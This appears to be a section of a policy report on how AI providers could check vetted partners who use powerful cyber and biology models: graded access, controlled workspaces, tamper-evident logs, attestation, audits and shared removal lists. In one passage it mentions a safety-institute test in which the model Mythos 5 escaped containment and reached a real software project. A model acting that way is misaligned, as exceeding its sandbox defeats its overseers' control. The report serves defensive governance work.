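| OpenAI's four assessors | An agreed scope for each | They publish, but OpenAI can ask for delays | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Depends on the agreed scope |
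| Auditors under the accord | Model safety | Not among the December commitments | Not among the December commitments | Not among the December commitments |

As publicly described, these arrangements mostly examine what models do and how companies develop them. A company could do well on both and still fail to follow up on a suspicious partner. None of the arrangements clearly assigns anyone to sample partner accounts, read the alerts and check how the provider responded.

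### What the public can count

Even without an auditor, outsiders could learn something from regularly published statistics. The State Department reports each year how many Blue Lantern checks it began and closed and how many ended unfavorably. These figures can't measure how common diversion is, but they show that officials check buyers and sometimes reject their explanations.

AI providers' best-known figures are membership totals, such as the 2,000 organizations and workspaces in OpenAI's Daybreak. Readers can't tell from a total how many applicants a provider refused, or how many partners it investigated or expelled. OpenAI would have refused about 5 percent of applications if the 2,000 came from 2,100, but 80 percent if they came from 10,000. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published expulsion figures.

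Even NSO Group has published figures of this kind. Its 2021 report gave the share of potential sales it had refused and the number of customers it had disconnected. Nobody outside the company could check these figures, and publishing them didn't stop its customers from targeting journalists. But critics could compare them with the abuse that researchers were finding.

The number of expulsions would be hard to interpret by itself. Three in a year could mean that nearly all partners behaved well or that the provider missed most of the abuse. Knowing how each investigation started would help. Outsiders would have some reason to trust the provider's monitor if it had found 30 of 40 confirmed cases. But if victims and journalists had found 30 of them, the provider would have a detection problem that would not show up in its membership figures.

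## What stronger checks have been proposed, and what would each catch?

If victims and journalists kept reporting abuse to a provider, it could strengthen its checks by limiting what each partner gets, making partners work inside a supervised system, keeping records that nobody can secretly change, or giving partners more duties. Many of the detailed proposals come from biology, where laboratories and databases already screen their users.

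### Graded access

Graded access means giving users only as much capability as their work and their security justify. One version in cybersecurity is called differential access. The developer assesses how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are, then how safely each defender could use them and how many people depend on that defender's work. It gives everyone access to weaker models, gives vetted defenders access to stronger ones under monitoring, and denies access to the most dangerous ones by default.

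A developer could help defenders without giving them access to the model. It could run the model against a hospital's network, with the hospital's permission, and give the hospital a list of weaknesses. The hospital would then have no login to share or lose, but it would have to let the developer into its most sensitive systems.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers already follow much of this logic. The companies could go further by giving security firms a model with only cybersecurity skills, so that a stolen login wouldn't also provide help with biology. Researchers don't yet know whether they can narrow a model this way without making it much less useful.

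*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four risk levels. The paper, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, sets stricter conditions for downloading a model than for using it on a host's servers.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may use it on the host's servers | Who may download the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
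| Low | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| Medium | Identifiable, legitimate users | Those who also have a reason to use it |
| High | Those who also have a reason to use it | Those with a specific project that requires it |

Tools that are open to anyone need no checks. Where users must be identifiable and legitimate, the host might only check for an institutional email address. Where they need a specific project, the host would look at grant documents and might call a colleague who knows the project. That call is a stronger check than verifying identity again because it tests the applicant's story against someone else's. OpenAI already does some of this. According to its *trusted access for biology research*, applicants need a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for their organization, and a research purpose that fits its mission.

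In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) propose restricting access by how dangerous the information is instead of by tool. Models would refuse the most dangerous questions from nearly everyone, answer less dangerous ones only for verified researchers, and answer ordinary biology questions for everyone. But they warn that researchers may share credentials, impostors may fool the checks, and intent is harder to verify than identity. Graded access therefore does more to limit the damage dishonest users can do than to identify them.

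Comparing a researcher's work with its declared purpose would catch some misuse. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) gives the example of a vaccine researcher whose designs resemble viral proteins. A reviewer would let that work continue, but would ask questions if the user had claimed to be studying mitochondria. The check would miss someone who used vaccine research as a cover story.

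These checks burden some honest users more than others. Carter and Butchello report that tests of legitimacy often favor established, well-funded institutions over newer ones and those in poorer countries. They want hosts to use flexible criteria, and one expert they interviewed wanted a person, not just software, to judge applications.

A refused user can also look for a more permissive model. Marshall and colleagues put 398 risky biology questions to 52 models. The strictest model refused 96.4 percent on average, and the most permissive refused only 5.6 percent. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, so their results measure access to information, not the ability to cause harm. Specialized tools are often open as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. Grading access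 to one model is most useful when that model is much better than the open alternatives.

### Controlled workspaces

In a trusted research environment, approved people bring their code to protected data, and someone checks the results before release. Operators commonly organize the checks under five headings: safe people, projects, data, settings and outputs. England's OpenSAFELY is a trusted research environment for health records. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such environments for the two most hazardous of its five levels of pathogen data.

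Suppose a university team wants to train a model that predicts which variants of a virus would escape existing vaccines, so that manufacturers can update them. If the virus belongs to a family that could cause a pandemic, this data would probably fall into the highest level. The project might go like this:

1. The university signs an agreement that limits the data to this project. The operator checks the researchers' identities and training.
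2. The researchers write their code elsewhere and send it in. They can't download the data.
3. The code runs on an isolated machine that accepts no connections from the internet and installs only approved software. The system logs every job.
4. The team asks to take out a chart of the model's accuracy, the genetic sequences of the worst variants, and the trained model. The reviewer releases the chart and keeps the rest inside.
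5. A vaccine manufacturer that wants to use the model has to apply for access to the workspace.

Keeping the data and model weights inside the operator's environment gives strong protection against transfer and security violations. The reviewer may also notice a purpose violation in the code or results. The operator can add decoy records that no honest project should need to open. But a researcher could still remember a result, photograph the screen or hide information in an innocent-looking chart.

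The main drawbacks are cost and delay. Secure computers powerful enough to train AI models are expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared platform. They also want guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right to appeal to a neutral party, because committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for genetic data. Trusted research environments have a good record in health research, but that record doesn't include large AI training runs.

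A cybersecurity version could run the model's agent on a machine that can reach only the client's systems. This would address the containment failure in the AISI test, where Mythos 5 reached a real software project. It would also record what the agent's commands did. Checking outputs would be less effective than in biology, because penetration testers have to give the client a description of its weaknesses, which is often the most dangerous output.

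### Logs that reveal tampering

A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash. In a chained log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Here is a simplified log with made-up hashes:

| Entry | Event | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tester logs in | None | 7f2 |
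| 2 | Request about a bank's login page | 7f2 | c41 |
| 3 | Request about a hospital's server | c41 | 9be |
| 4 | Tester logs out | 9be | 03d |

If a manager deletes entry 3, entry 4 still refers to 9be, but the entry now before it has the hash c41. Anyone who checks the chain will see the break. The manager could change entry 4 to refer to c41, but that would change entry 4's hash, and in a longer log he would have to recalculate every later entry too.

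Someone who controls the whole log can do that. They can also cut off the end, because what remains is still a valid chain. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, explain that detecting either change requires someone else to hold a copy of the latest hash. They built a chained log into a prototype that screens plans for editing human genomes, but left users to arrange the outside copy. In the example, an auditor who received the hash 03d that evening would know that a rewritten log was not the original.

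The auditor should be independent of both the provider and the partner. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's integrity checks for its cloud logs require trusting Amazon, so they don't help if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

Chained logs and similar methods are well tested and take few resources to run. According to *Right to History* (2026), public logs based on hashes protect billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and a log of 80 million events needs only about 3 kilobytes of proof. Chained logs also needn't conflict with deleting private text. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that makes old content unreadable but keeps its hashes, so the chain still passes the check.

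Keeping hashes could even help with the investigation that starts on day 60, after the provider has deleted the text. If the bank found an exact copy of the model's output, the provider could hash it and look for a match. Changing a single character would defeat this search, so it would catch only careless attackers.

A chained log protects entries after they are recorded. It can't reveal an unlogged request or correct a false explanation in the log. It preserves evidence of all three kinds of violation, but by itself it detects only tampering.

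### Customer-held logs and an outside auditor

Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer arrangements, some customers store their own monitoring data, so a suspected firm would control the evidence. To reduce that problem, the firm could send an auditor the latest hash every day and agree in its contract to open the relevant entries after a serious alert.

The firm could still withhold or destroy the entire log, but that would break a specific promise, and the provider could suspend the firm without first proving what the missing entries contained. Paragon's experience in Italy shows why the provider needs this promise in advance. Paragon proposed a check only after the scandal began, and the government declined.

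Honest firms would risk exposing clients' secrets to the auditor, so the auditor should see only entries relevant to the alert. Finding enough auditors may be harder than building the system. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, reached a similar conclusion about a related proposal. They consider the technology mature but warn that nobody yet has the authority to run a shared system, that the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and that institutions have limited capacity to review the records.

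### Proving which program is running

Berke and colleagues' proposal also uses hardware to sign records, so that a DNA manufacturer could check how a customer's design was created. A related technique, hardware attestation, lets a processor sign a statement identifying the program it has loaded. A bank could use it to confirm that the software scanning its private prompts is the version an auditor approved. A provider could confirm that a partner hasn't switched off logging, or that a request comes from an approved machine.

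Checking that requests come from an approved machine running an approved program would mainly catch transfer and security violations. It would stop a thief who had a copied key but not the right machine. It would not catch an employee who misused the right machine, and it could miss cases where the approved program has a flaw or receives false information from other software.

The hardware needed for attestation adds expense and complexity, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that many academic researchers don't have it. They also doubt that it can keep sensitive data hidden throughout a research project. Companies already use attestation in other kinds of computing, but using it to verify what vetted AI partners do is still mostly a proposal.

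### More duties for the partner

A provider could require each partner to **name an officer** who approves users, keeps the records and answers alerts. The United States already does this for dangerous pathogens and toxins. According to Feldman and colleagues, laboratories must register, name responsible officials and control access, and the Justice Department assesses the people who will handle the material. They propose that research institutions similarly vouch for users of biological AI tools, and a university that kept vouching for bad users could lose access for everyone there.

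An officer is most useful against carelessness, such as shared passwords and forgotten accounts, and less useful when the firm's owners are the criminals, because the officer works for them. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn that insiders can get around verification, authorization and monitoring. The duty also costs a three-person firm proportionally more than it costs a bank.

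**Proof of permission for each target.** OpenAI can already demand documents after an alert, but a guilty firm could forge them after being asked. A firm could rule this out by sending the provider the hash of each signed scope of work before the test begins. The provider would learn nothing about the client unless it later asked for the document, and the firm couldn't replace the document without changing the hash. A dishonest firm could still prepare a forgery in advance, so the provider would need to confirm serious cases with the client. This is one of the few proposals aimed directly at purpose violations in cybersecurity.

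**A record of flaws.** Inspectors can ask what happened to each software flaw a partner found, even though they can't count copies of it. The partner would list every flaw it found using the model, along with the date it told the software maker. If the provider finds signs of 40 flaws in its logs and the partner has listed 25, the partner has to explain the other 15, some of which may be duplicates or mistakes by the model. This could expose a partner that was hoarding flaws, but not one that reported a flaw and also sold it. The list would be valuable to thieves until the software makers had fixed everything on it. OpenAI's addendum does not require such a list.

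**Unannounced audits.** An auditor who arrives without warning may find shared logins or missing scopes that a firm would have fixed before an announced visit. If a provider had 2,000 partners and audited 100 at random each year, each would have a 5 percent chance of an audit that year. Even if every audit caught every violation, the audits would deter a dishonest partner only if getting caught meant losing more than 19 times what it stood to gain. Visits would also interrupt work and expose clients' secrets. A less intrusive version would pick five old requests at random and give the firm an hour to produce the matching scopes. Published terms for AI partners don't provide for either kind of audit.

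**Access that expires.** RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends limiting how long outside evaluators have access to a model, and the same rule could apply to customers. It would cut off former employees whose logins were never removed. If people leave at random times, those logins would stay open for an average of six months with yearly renewal and about two weeks with monthly renewal. Renewal wouldn't catch a dishonest user who repeats the original lie. Frequent renewal is also a nuisance, and it could lock out a defender during an attack unless the provider allows a grace period. Anthropic already makes approved organizations replace their keys every seven days, but that doesn't involve checking whether the user should still have access.

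### Sharing the names of removed users

A firm that OpenAI expels can then apply to Anthropic. Feldman and colleagues propose that companies hosting biological AI tools keep a shared list of the people and institutions they have removed, much as banks share information about suspected money launderers. This would make expulsion a heavier penalty, and might make providers more willing to expel a customer because they would worry less about losing the business to a competitor.

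The privacy objection is serious because providers make mistakes. In the earlier example of 5,000 accounts, the provider identified 13 users as abusers after monitoring and human review, but about five of them were honest. If the provider shared all 13 names, those five could lose access everywhere.

The list also creates a competition problem. A few large companies that jointly refuse a customer may look like a cartel, and a provider could use the list against a competitor. Providers could reduce both problems by listing only proven, serious violations, stating the reason, deleting old entries and letting an independent body hear appeals. These protections would make the list shorter and slower to update, but they seem justified because being listed could end someone's career.

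An expelled user could register a new company or use an open model. Feldman and colleagues concede that their system would not fully stop a state that can set up a front institution, and would not control models that people run themselves. Anthropic has taken a step toward such a system by sharing technical signs of distillation with other AI companies. A provider can use these signs to recognize an attack, but not to find out whether a new applicant was expelled elsewhere.

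### Proposals and violations compared

"In use" in the table means that somebody already applies the check, though sometimes in another field.

| Proposal | Purpose violations | Transfer violations | Security violations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded access | Limits the harm | Limits what a borrowed login gives | Limits what a stolen login gives | In use at OpenAI and Anthropic; finer biology grades proposed |
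| Controlled workspace | May reveal them in code or results | Blocks most copying | Strong protection | In use for health records; proposed for pathogen data |
| Chained log with an outside copy | Preserves evidence | Preserves evidence | Preserves evidence and reveals tampering | In use for web certificates; built into AI prototypes |
| Customer-held log open to an auditor | Can reveal them after an alert | Can reveal them after an alert | Can reveal misused logins | Customer storage in use; auditor's access only proposed |
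| Hardware attestation | Little effect | Blocks use from unapproved machines | Blocks copied keys and altered software | In use in other computing; mostly proposed here |
| Named officer | Helps if the officer is honest | Helps control who has access | Helps prevent carelessness | In use for dangerous pathogens; proposed for biological AI |
| Proof of permission for each target | Directly addresses unauthorized tests | Little effect | May expose a thief who has no proof | Requests after an alert allowed; routine proof only proposed |
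| Record of flaws | Can reveal hoarding | May expose unreported sales | Little effect | Only proposed |
| Unannounced audits | May find missing permissions | May find unapproved users | May find shared logins | Only proposed |
| Expiring access | Little effect | Ends forgotten sharing | Closes old logins | In use for keys; proposed for approvals |
| Shared list of removed users | Stops some repeat offenders | Stops some repeat offenders | Little effect | Technical signs shared; list of users only proposed |
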